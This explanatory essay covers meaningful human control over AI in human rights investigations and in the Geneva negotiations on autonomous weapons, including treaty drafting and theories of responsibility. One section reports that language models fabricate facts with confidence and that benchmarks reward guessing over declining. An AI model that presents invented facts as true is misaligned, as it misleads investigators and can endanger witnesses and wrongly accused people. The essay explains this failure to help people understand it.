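# Meaningful human control over AI in documentation and accountability

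## How abuses are documented, and where AI takes part

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough understanding, time, authority and responsibility to determine what an AI-assisted process does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The requirement also applies to documenting serious harm. Investigators of killings, torture and forced displacement now use AI to find, sort, translate and summarise their material, and sometimes to write up the results.

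Police and prosecutors document abuses to build criminal cases for national and international courts. Military investigators examine strikes by their own forces, and journalists and human rights groups publish findings under their own names. The United Nations sets up commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions. OHCHR's *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015), the UN human rights office's guide for such bodies, describes them as temporary, non-judicial bodies that investigate alleged violations and recommend action but do not convict anyone.

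Investigators' powers differ considerably. Police can seize a phone, but a UN commission may be unable to enter the country, in which case its staff interview refugees across the border and rely on public material. Open-source investigation, which uses publicly available material such as social media videos and satellite images, is most valuable in that situation. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, is a manual for it. Much of the raw footage now comes from the communities under attack, who record abuses on their own phones, as *Human rights documentation is dead. Long live human rights documentation!* (Olgado, 2025) describes.

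If a report mistakenly reveals who spoke to investigators, the witness may face reprisals. If it leaves out a death, the family may lose its claim to redress. A wrong name in a list of commanders puts an innocent person under suspicion of a war crime. One exposed error also helps anyone who wants to deny the next report. Olgado warns that deepfakes and manipulated videos already make it easier to discredit genuine evidence; an invented quotation in an official report would have the same effect.

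### From raw material to public account

In an imagined case, a missile hits a covered market in a town that outside investigators cannot enter. Bystanders film the smoke, the wounded, and a twisted piece of metal with a partial serial number. Most post their clips. One woman gives hers to a local human rights group, along with a statement, and asks the group to keep her name out of everything.

The two kinds of software discussed below are classifiers and language models. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled and sorts items into categories, usually with a score. For example, it might label a clip as showing an explosion, with a score of 0.92. A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, and can summarise, translate and draft.

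Collection begins with searches for place names, dates and hashtags, ideally in every local language and script. A language model can suggest search terms and translate the results, and a classifier can scan new uploads for blast damage. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley want investigators to consider, before they download anything, whether the item is relevant, plausibly reliable, safe to open and likely to disappear. Graphic footage can be strong evidence of a crime and is among the material platforms are most likely to remove, so investigators often have to save it first. Searches, and software that ranks the clips they find, miss abuses that nobody filmed or wrote about online. A strike on a market may leave dozens of clips, but rape in a detention cell probably leaves none, and a woman who shares a phone with male relatives may never write about it online.

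Next the group has to preserve its material so that it can withstand scrutiny years later. It does this with a chain of custody, a record of who held each item of evidence, when, and what they did to it. OHCHR wants this record to include at least the time, date and place of receipt, the names of the giver and the receiver, notes on origin and validity, and a unique number. For digital files, investigators can add a hash value, a short string that a program computes from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel changes the string. A matching hash therefore shows that the file has not changed since someone computed the first one, but not whether the video was genuine at that time.

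Prosecutors must typically establish authenticity and chain of custody before a court admits open-source material, so a careless download can make a good video inadmissible. If AI software sharpens the market footage or translates the woman's statement, the output is a new item whose history must also be recorded, and the original must be kept with it. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley tell investigators who monitor websites with automated tools to record each tool's name, its version and what they entered into it. The same practice would suit language models, because their output can change with the version and the wording of a request.

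By now the group may hold thousands of files, many of them duplicates, irrelevant, or from another war. Classifiers are well suited to sorting these. They can group copies of the same clip, pick out frames with weapons or bodies, and rank the files most likely to be relevant first, while a language model tags statements by place and type of harm. The more serious error is ranking a relevant clip near the bottom, because reviewers may never open it and so never discover the mistake, whereas an irrelevant clip near the top only wastes ten minutes.

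Investigators verify an item by establishing that it is what its source claims and that it supports the conclusion they draw from it. OHCHR notes that video can raise doubts about whether someone altered the images, whether the incident occurred at all, and whether the people on screen committed the acts. In the market example, an analyst might match a minaret and a row of shopfronts with satellite images from before and after the strike. AI can help by translating the shop signs, flagging signs of editing or suggesting who a person might be from their face. But Olgado cautions that automated transcription, translation and face recognition can misread context, particularly in conflict zones.

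Investigators then look for corroboration, which is support for a claim from an independent source. OHCHR recommends aiming for two other independent and reliable sources, but accepts that one may be enough when the original source is reliable. The investigator's own observation of a witness's scars may count as that one source. Victims of sexual violence or torture often have no second source to offer. In those cases, the investigator can check the details of the account against what is generally known and the pattern of similar incidents.

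Establishing that sources are independent is difficult, and AI makes it easier to count one source as several. Six uploads of one video are one source. A witness's statement, a machine translation of it, and a machine summary of that translation are also one source. Two models that agree about a blurred face may have been trained on the same photographs, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

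Analysis turns verified items into findings about what hit the market and when, which unit fired, and who gave the order. It also establishes whether the attack broke humanitarian law, which depends partly on whether there was a military target nearby. A language model can assemble a timeline from two hundred statements or compare the facts with the elements of a crime, but it can also mistakenly treat two officers with the same surname as one person.

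The same tools can then draft the report, which makes the woman's request relevant again. OHCHR requires informed consent to specify how investigators may use a statement and with whom they may share it, even when the recipient is another UN agency. A group that pastes her words into a commercial chatbot has arguably shared them with the company, which she did not agree to. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley also note that companies may give in to government pressure to hand over private information.

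The standard of proof is how sure a body must be before it states a finding. Criminal courts convict only on proof "beyond reasonable doubt". UN commissions do not decide guilt, and OHCHR reports that most have used "reasonable suspicion" or "reasonable grounds to believe". A few, including the 2011 inquiry on Libya, chose the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. For the commission on North Korea, reasonable grounds meant reliable information, consistent with other material, that would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that the event had occurred. The same market file could therefore support a UN finding about a brigade but be too weak to convict the brigade's commander.

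A classifier's score does not correspond to any of these standards. A score of 0.92 reflects how closely a clip resembles the training examples for "explosion". It may not mean a 92% chance that the clip shows an explosion, and it certainly does not mean a 92% chance that this missile hit this market. Someone still has to judge whether all the evidence in the file would persuade a prudent person.

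### Why language models fabricate

A fabrication, usually called a hallucination, is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

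Part of their explanation lies in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Spelling has patterns, so models rarely misspell. Birthdays have none. Imagine a program that must sort plausible statements into true and false after training on that text: for a birthday that the text never mentions, it can do no better than chance. Kalai and colleagues prove that generating true statements is in a sense harder than this sorting task. Roughly,

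$$\text{rate of false output} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of sorting mistakes}$$

The exact bound subtracts two corrections. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones (each person has 364 wrong birthdays), and the other is small when the model's probabilities fit the training text well. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should give made-up answers for at least about 20% of birthdays. The names of the people who died in the market, the minute of the strike and the serial number on the fragment are the same kind of fact as a birthday.

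None of this makes fabrication inevitable. A program that always outputs "I don't know" never fabricates, as the same researchers point out, and later training could teach a model to decline more often. But they argue that the field's tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* on average, while a blank scores zero, so guessing is always the better choice. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guess would average *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is above zero only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. Human feedback probably adds to the pressure to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and how training then rewards that confidence.

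Researchers differ on how much better training can reduce fabrication. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the argument about tests alongside a stronger mathematical result, that no language model can avoid fabrication on every possible input. It also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. The mathematical result leaves plenty of room for improvement on ordinary inputs, and current models differ enormously in how much of that improvement they have achieved.

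The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced. The model faces hard factual questions in law, health and other fields, without documents or search tools, and with an instruction to answer only if confident. The "hallucination rate" is then

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{declined}}$$

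Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for the more capable Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort.

When GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and otherwise declined or gave a partly correct answer. The 59% is therefore not the share of all its answers that are false. Argon answers about 48 questions in 100 correctly, so a 4% rate on the other 52 leaves about two false answers. Carbon gets 58 right and roughly five wrong. Knowing a lot and declining when unsure are separate abilities, since GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on this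 test despite its 59% rate.

Investigators usually give the model the file, which the test does not do. That should prevent many guesses, but a model can also contradict text it has been given. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three, although there is only one. A summary of a witness statement can go wrong in the same way, and it will read as smoothly as a correct one.

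### Where the person stands

Someone has to catch such errors, and organisations place that person at different stages of the process. The group with the market file might have a translator approve each machine translation before it enters the record. This is slow, though, and after the first thousand items the translator may start approving them out of habit.

For sorting, the group might choose supervision, in which the classifier runs by itself while an analyst checks samples of its output and can change the settings or stop it. This works when problems become visible in time to fix them, but if the classifier wrongly puts a video at the bottom of the pile, the analyst won't see the mistake in time.

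The group could instead let the software finish, then check a random hundred summaries against the original statements. This audit can show how often the system fails and lead to a correction, but anyone who has already read a witness's name in a summary will still know it.

An organisation could truthfully describe any of these arrangements as human oversight, but a person's presence does not always amount to control. An approver who has nine seconds to check each translation from a language she cannot read decides very little, while an auditor with the originals, a free week and the power to hold back a report may decide a great deal.

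## How meaningful human control developed in arms control and military practice

Article 36, a small British disarmament group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate on autonomous weapons in a 2013 paper on UK policy. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The British government had already promised that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 considered this promise too vague, because even a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in some sense controlling a weapon.

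Later that year Article 36 set out three requirements for human control. The people who plan an attack must have adequate information about the area, why a system has proposed a particular object as a target, and the weapon's likely effects there. An operator must start the attack with a deliberate act. Whoever assesses the information and launches the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group wanted these requirements to apply to each individual attack, because otherwise a commander could switch a weapon on once and leave it to choose targets for a month.

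### Competing definitions

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, worried that a strict standard might rule out weapons that almost nobody objects to. For example, a sailor who fires a homing missile at a ship beyond the horizon cannot watch it arrive. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they asked for informed, conscious decisions by operators who know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. They also asked for careful design, testing and training. This moves part of the control to the years before an attack, because an operator about to fire can't make up for a sensor that nobody tested in fog.

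Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who was a director of Article 36, started from two cases that most people reject. One is a machine that uses force with no human control, and the other is a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is happening. In their 2016 briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, they call for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, and human judgement in time to intervene. They also call for accountability and treat control as continuing after the attack. On this view, an inquiry into a bad strike is part of controlling the weapon, because its findings can change how people use it next time. Philosophers later developed related conditions, called tracking and tracing.

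The US Department of Defense framed its requirement around human "judgment" rather than "control". Its Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012, a few months before Article 36's paper, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept this central requirement. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, US officials argued that "judgment" was the better term because the right level depends on the weapon and the setting, and because an operator who reflexively approves every strike the software recommends controls the trigger but exercises very little judgment.

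This is a good objection to any definition that only requires a person to press a button. It applies less well to Article 36's version, which already required the operator to know why the object was a target. "Appropriate" has its own weakness, because the state that builds the weapon usually decides what the word means.

### The Geneva drafts

Governments negotiate about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Informal talks began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017.

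In 2023 the member states told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. This left open whether the result would be a treaty or a political declaration. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025) acknowledged that states had no mandate to negotiate a treaty but treated the work as a basis for one. The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a single draft, known as the rolling text, which he revised after each round.

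The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This was meant to support compliance with international law, in particular international humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight a war. Under that law, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and take precautions. The phrase was more flexible than "meaningful human control" because "context-appropriate" allowed the amount and form of control to vary with the situation.

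The draft balanced this flexibility with specific measures. Suppose a commander launches a drone to hunt for enemy radars. Under the draft, the commander's state should ensure that a person assesses the legal obligations and that the commander can anticipate the drone's effects. The state should also limit the kinds of target, the area, the flying time and the number of attacks the drone can make by itself. The drone should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, including by learning in flight. Someone should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to disable itself.

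Under other clauses, states should test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators and reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. States also had to have effective ways to investigate incidents that might involve violations. Some observers still found the central phrase too loose. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a few wanted the text to emphasise that people must always keep judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions.

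### Which word "human" belongs to

By the summer of 2026 the drafts referred to "human judgement and control". During the final week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgement". In the new phrase "human" described only "judgement", and delegations spent much of the week on the change. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's debate, contains the main arguments.

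Israel supported the change because the old phrase, read as a single concept, could suggest that a person must supervise the weapon throughout its operation. Its delegate argued that people can also exercise judgement beforehand, through the weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom considered human mechanisms only one part of the controls that armed forces use. In its view, people must continue to make the legal judgements.

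Pakistan objected that people take control measures as well as make judgements. They set the area's boundaries and the duration, and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. If only "judgement" is described as human, a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Norway called the old phrase "already a major concession" and was reluctant to give up more. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the meeting, likewise asked states to link "human" to both "judgement" and "control".

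The dispute over wording reflected a practical disagreement about what a commander must be able to do once a weapon is running. Ireland had proposed that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore responded that in air defence, incoming missiles may leave only seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that the wording did not require constant control. On Norway's reading, if the law requires a new judgement because circumstances have changed, a person must be able to apply it to the system at that time.

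Pakistan's delegate drew what is probably the most useful distinction of the debate, between a commander's care before launch and capacity to restrain the weapon afterwards. A commander who took every care but had no such capacity would still satisfy a text that required only a careful decision in advance. In Singapore's air defence example, advance limits may be all that is possible, but they can be strict, restricting the weapon to a small area, a short period and fast incoming objects. Advance limits offer much less protection when a weapon searches a city for six hours, because the people below will have moved.

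The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop humanitarian law, took a position between the two camps. Its delegate agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but said that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. On this view, the air defence system may be acceptable if its users can anticipate, direct and limit what it does.

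The chair's order prevailed. A few days later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Italy's delegate described the adopted report as saying that people exercise control "directly or indirectly". France's delegate also took the report to reaffirm that humans exercise control over these systems. This largely answers Pakistan's fear about a machine controlling itself, but it does not settle how far a commander must be able to intervene after launch.

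### What the final report lost

The loss of detailed safeguards probably matters more than the order of the words. The South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), in *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), compared the adopted report with the June 2026 draft and found several clauses missing. Most of the missing clauses had already appeared in the December draft.

| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
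|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Prohibits their use | No such clause |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | States "shall refrain", with an exception for training and countermeasures | No such clause |
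| Number of attacks a weapon may make by itself | Asks for a limit | No such limit |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | No such clause |
| Later modifications to an existing weapon | Asks for a legal review | No such clause |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Does not name them | Does not name them, although the June and July drafts did |

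States gave different reasons for the deletions. The chair removed the clause on manufacture and transfer on 3 September. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but continued to support the text.

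Some states objected to the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limit", 한겨레21 reports, because the law requires attackers to make a reasonable assessment with the information they have, and events on the battlefield are often unexpected. The United States considered the clause redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria could not understand the objections, since the clause had long been in the text without complaint and, in its view, reflected existing law.

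Russia, India and Israel also questioned what terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" meant. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day. Traceability, for example, would mean recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey argued that it was unrealistic to demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan agreed that this was unattainable but still wanted the system to be predictable. All four terms were dropped.

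Brazil's delegate later complained that predictability, reliability and traceability had been in "all the previous versions". But the December draft does not contain those words. It covered part of their substance, since it required users to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects and asked for testing. The later drafts made the requirement explicit. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, included it among the elements that states had to keep.

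Traceability is the most serious loss for investigators. Suppose a drone attacks a civilian lorry. If the armed forces have kept its sensor data, its settings and the commands it received, investigators can examine whether the software misread the lorry, the operator set the wrong area or the commander ignored a warning. Without those records, they may be able to show only that the drone attacked. Moon A-young of the Korean peace group Peacemomo, who followed the session in Geneva, made a similar point to the weekly, saying that there was now a weaker basis for retracing what went wrong.

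Even so, the deletions do not make an indiscriminate weapon lawful. Panama's delegate stressed after the session that the elements are not binding and cannot weaken existing prohibitions. The final report also keeps measures to put control and judgement into practice, and paragraphs on responsibility. Governments mainly gave up agreed guidance on how to follow the law with this kind of weapon, and a stronger starting point for a treaty.

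The definition, however, became broader in at least one respect. Paragraph 25 covers any combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without its operator stepping in. On 4 September the chair said, according to a United Nations transcript, that what matters is a system's capability, whatever purpose it was designed for. He also distinguished between targets that people have identified, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the system chooses. Giving a weapon only a class of targets does not take it outside the definition.

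In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari sees a problem with the new phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that only sends data to a missile battery. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is closest may fire, so the parts that make up the "weapon" can change from one attack to the next. Sari therefore suggests that equipment that is not itself a weapon may need a legal review because it could feed data to an autonomous one.

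### Arguments for and against new law

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing humanitarian law and prohibits autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. Soldiers are at risk as well as civilians, since the law protects combatants who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups. Their use in law enforcement would probably violate human rights law, because officers may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

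For other targets, the ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, some objects are lawful targets only because of their use, which can change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The bus may be a lawful target while the soldiers are on board, but an autonomous weapon that attacks it an hour later may hit civilian passengers instead. The December draft still restricted attacks to "military objects", but the July draft did not, and the ICRC asked states to restore a version of the restriction.

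Austria's argument is mainly about consistency. Its delegate warned in September that if every state decides for itself how much control is enough, a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, stresses responsibility. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that such control depends on users having a working understanding of the system. It is hard to blame a commander who could not have known what a weapon would do, and the weapon itself cannot be put on trial.

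Russia opposes additional prohibitions. Its delegate said that humanitarian law already applies in full and that these weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with that law but wants each state to decide what form it takes. That is close to the outcome Austria fears. Outsiders would also find it hard to check a promise of control that each government defines and assesses for itself.

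Turkey joined the September consensus with a long list of reservations. It understood that "control and human judgement" did not create a legal standard beyond existing law or require constant, direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Because it has not joined Additional Protocol I, it did not want the report's many uses of "must" to impose duties from that treaty.

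The United States also considers existing law sufficient. In March 2026 a Reuters story in ThePrint listed it with Russia among the opponents of new binding instruments. But the US delegation was among the warmer supporters of the September report, and praised its definition and its explanation of how control relates to judgement. The delegation wanted more work on applying existing rules and reviewing modified weapons, and it wanted states to share their practices voluntarily. Sharing could spread good methods, but states with poor methods could choose not to take part.

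Existing law already covers much of this. Whatever the weapon, a commander must distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh civilian harm and take precautions. The case for a treaty depends on whether these general duties give enough guidance for a system that makes some of its choices after the commander's last decision. They seem not to, since governments that all accept the same rules disagree about what a commander must be able to do after launch. Singapore pointed out, however, that a treaty will hardly be effective if the states that build these weapons don't join.

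### The November conference

Support for negotiations grew as the text developed. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 countries that supported the work as a basis for negotiations. After the report's adoption, Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that it regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress of the talks, but judged it a sufficient foundation. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand wanted the next conference to authorise negotiations. Austria's delegate warned that more discussion would not resolve the remaining issues.

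The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW ended on 21 November 2026. Nearly 100 countries had called for negotiations on a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to the press summary reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The United States and others opposed a specific mandate for such negotiations. The conference instead set a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument, without deciding the instrument's legal status.

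Stop Killer Robots and other campaigners called the result the lowest common denominator. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. Both descriptions are fair, because diplomats can now draft an instrument rather than only list its elements, but any state that opposes binding rules can still prevent the CCW from adopting them.

"Meaningful human control" never became the agreed wording, but the phrase is still used outside the text. The ICRC used it during the conference in the full headline of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), which warned that states must act now to preserve such control over the use of force. The phrase remains useful partly because it can describe what is missing when a person is present and has approved everything.

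### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. In 2019 an analyst had noted changes at the site in a software tool that had no connection to the target database, so a planner who relied on the database would not have seen the note. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting step.

The known failure at Minab was an ordinary record-keeping one. Someone had noticed the change years earlier, but the information did not reach the record that mattered. People have suspected that AI picked the wrong target, but a human planner working without AI could have made the same mistake from the same entry. An AI system might have made things worse by processing old entries faster than people could question them, but this has not been established.

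The definitions from the weapons debate are not equally useful here. Article 36's definition would make the fault easy to identify, since the people planning the attack lacked adequate information about the target area. So would Horowitz and Scharre's, which requires enough knowledge to judge whether an attack is lawful. The US phrase is less helpful, because a commander can exercise a great deal of judgement on a false premise. An approving officer might weigh the military advantage carefully, choose a suitable weapon, set the time of the attack and still be wrong about what was at the target location.

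The definition in paragraph 25 would probably not help, because a missile that people send to chosen coordinates plays no part in selecting the target. The general law of war still requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends partly on how they have organised their records. An analyst's note takes a minute to check if it appears beside the target, but attackers may never check it if it is stored in another program.

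A site that has changed over several years should be much easier to catch than the ICRC's bus, whose status changed within hours. A few routine arrangements would make catching it more likely, and none of them requires a new weapon or a better algorithm. The system could automatically attach new observations to the target's entry. Each entry could show when someone last compared it with current images, and the system could block an old entry from being passed on until a named person had checked it again. Vetting could be compulsory, with a log of who did it and what they looked at.

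A log would also help investigators, who need the target's entry as it stood on the day, the observations that were never added to it, and the names of the people who could have seen those observations. If vetting is optional and leaves no record, they may be able to establish that the entry was out of date but not whether anyone checked it. Investigators' own files can also be out of date. If a translator corrects a witness statement in an email and nobody updates the case file, a language model that summarises the file will repeat the old error, and the lawyer who approves the summary will have no reason to doubt it.

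## What makes human control meaningful: the theory and the legal tests

The weapons debate produced several lists of requirements, but no theory of why these requirements, rather than others, matter. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed one in 2018. They drew on the old free-will problem of how anyone can be responsible for an action that their genes or upbringing made inevitable. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had answered that people control what they do if their decision-making responds to reasons and they have accepted it as their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted both parts of this answer to systems of people and machines, which gave them two conditions, tracking and tracing.

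### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The "system" includes operators and procedures as well as software. People who plan air strikes presumably accept that they should not hit a school. Their planning process tracks that reason if it removes a building from the target list once someone notices that the building has become a school. At Minab, the analyst's note never reached the target database, so the process could not respond to it.

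Tracking depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different, so a run of correct results does not prove it. Suppose a translation tool turns every "maybe" into "yes". It translates confident witnesses correctly, but its output would have been the same if they had been unsure. The tool therefore does not track how certain a witness is, which matters to investigators.

People also have different reasons. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, separates the "proximal" reasons of people close to the machine from the "distal" reasons of designers, regulators and society. For example, an investigator may want to finish a file by Friday, while society wants innocent people kept off lists of suspects. A summarising tool can serve the first aim well and the second badly. The theory requires a response to the *relevant*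 moral reasons, but leaves it to ethics and law to determine which reasons are relevant.

The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person who designed or used the system. That person must know what the system can and cannot do, and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Calvert adds that they must be able to act.

Tracing can fail even when several people are involved, because it requires at least one person who both understands what the system can do and recognizes their own responsibility for what it does. For example, the driver of a partly automated car might know that a driver is responsible for a crash but believe the car can handle low sun. An engineer at the manufacturer might know that it can't, but regard crashes as the driver's problem.

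Neither condition requires anyone to operate the machine directly. People can meaningfully control a system that runs by itself for hours if it responds to the right reasons and someone suitable is responsible for it.

### The responsibility gap

The theory is meant to close what philosophers call a responsibility gap. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) defines such gaps as situations where it is inherently difficult to attribute responsibility to people for undesired events. It describes several causes, all of which occur in documentation work. AI can process material faster than people can supervise it. For example, a language model can summarise two hundred interviews before an investigator has read one. Even a system's designers may be unable to explain a particular output, such as why one sentence disappeared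 from a summary. Many people also contribute to the result, often with different interests.

Suppose an AI-assisted report names the wrong officer as the commander of a massacre. The investigator trusted the tool bought by the head of the investigator's unit, who had relied on the vendor's tests. The vendor had warned customers that the output might contain errors. All three may be telling the truth, but the wrongly named officer still has nobody to hold responsible.

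In a 2021 paper, Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps. There may be nobody to blame for an error, nobody who can explain it to the person it harmed, no official who can explain it to the public, or nobody who realised beforehand that preventing it was their job. The last gap is probably the most useful for investigators to look for, because they can find and close it before anyone is harmed. Tracing works the same way, by identifying who understands the system and accepts responsibility before anything goes wrong.

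More human control is not always better. Abbink and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot be drunk, and a transcription program does not get bored during the fortieth interview. The engineer Mary Cummings has argued that people make so many mistakes with automated weapons that it would be better to certify the machines, where they outperform people, than to insist on human control. Calvert replies that certification is a form of human control, because the person who certifies a system has a role in the chain that tracing examines. This answers the objection but uses "control" very broadly, since an investigator can learn very little about this morning's interview from a certificate issued three years ago.

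### From conditions to working rules

Tracking and tracing do not tell a designer what to build. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, an AI researcher at Delft, and colleagues therefore proposed four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. Applied to a tool that summarises interviews, they would mean roughly the following:

- The organisation defines the morally significant situations in which the tool may operate, and the tool stays within them. It might summarise interviews about damaged property but not those with children or survivors of torture.
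- People and software work from compatible pictures of the task. If investigators expect a summary to show how sure a witness was, and the developers tuned the model for brevity, the pictures are incompatible.
- Nobody bears more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the tool would justify.
- There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their responsibility, for example a log of who chose the settings, who requested the summary and who accepted it.

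Calvert compared work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, and derived nine operational principles, including tracking and tracing. Designers should also distinguish control close to the machine from control at a distance, examine the whole system including its rules and institutions, and involve the people it affects. They should decide which tasks belong to the person and which to the machine. The same conditions should guide the design of new systems and the evaluation of those already in use, and people should keep updating the system and their own skills.

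The remaining principle is redundancy, a backup for when the main form of control fails. Calvert notes that earlier theory did not include it. Redundancy is easy to add for interviews, since an organisation only has to keep the recording and have someone listen to parts of it.

Calvert's view of updating seems too optimistic for document review. Calvert holds that users gain control with experience because they learn what the technology can do. That is plausible for drivers, who notice when a car brakes late. But a reviewer who never sees what the summaries leave out gets no such feedback, and after reading fifty fluent ones she may have learned only that checking is a waste of time.

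### Too vague, or met only on paper

Critics have long complained that the concept is too abstract to apply. Calvert accepts much of this and quotes the military scholar Merel Ekelhof's warning that abstract concepts are of little use if they leave out the operational context. Two competent people could examine the same procedure and disagree about whether it "responds to the relevant reasons".

Calvert and colleagues developed a model for automated driving that assesses how far each person involved can exert meaningful control and calculates a score for tracing. Evaluators must therefore name these people and state what each can do. But the score is only as good as the judgements behind it, such as how well a driver understands the car. Calvert's 2025 framework also leaves most of tracking aside, because tracking depends on the technical details of each system.

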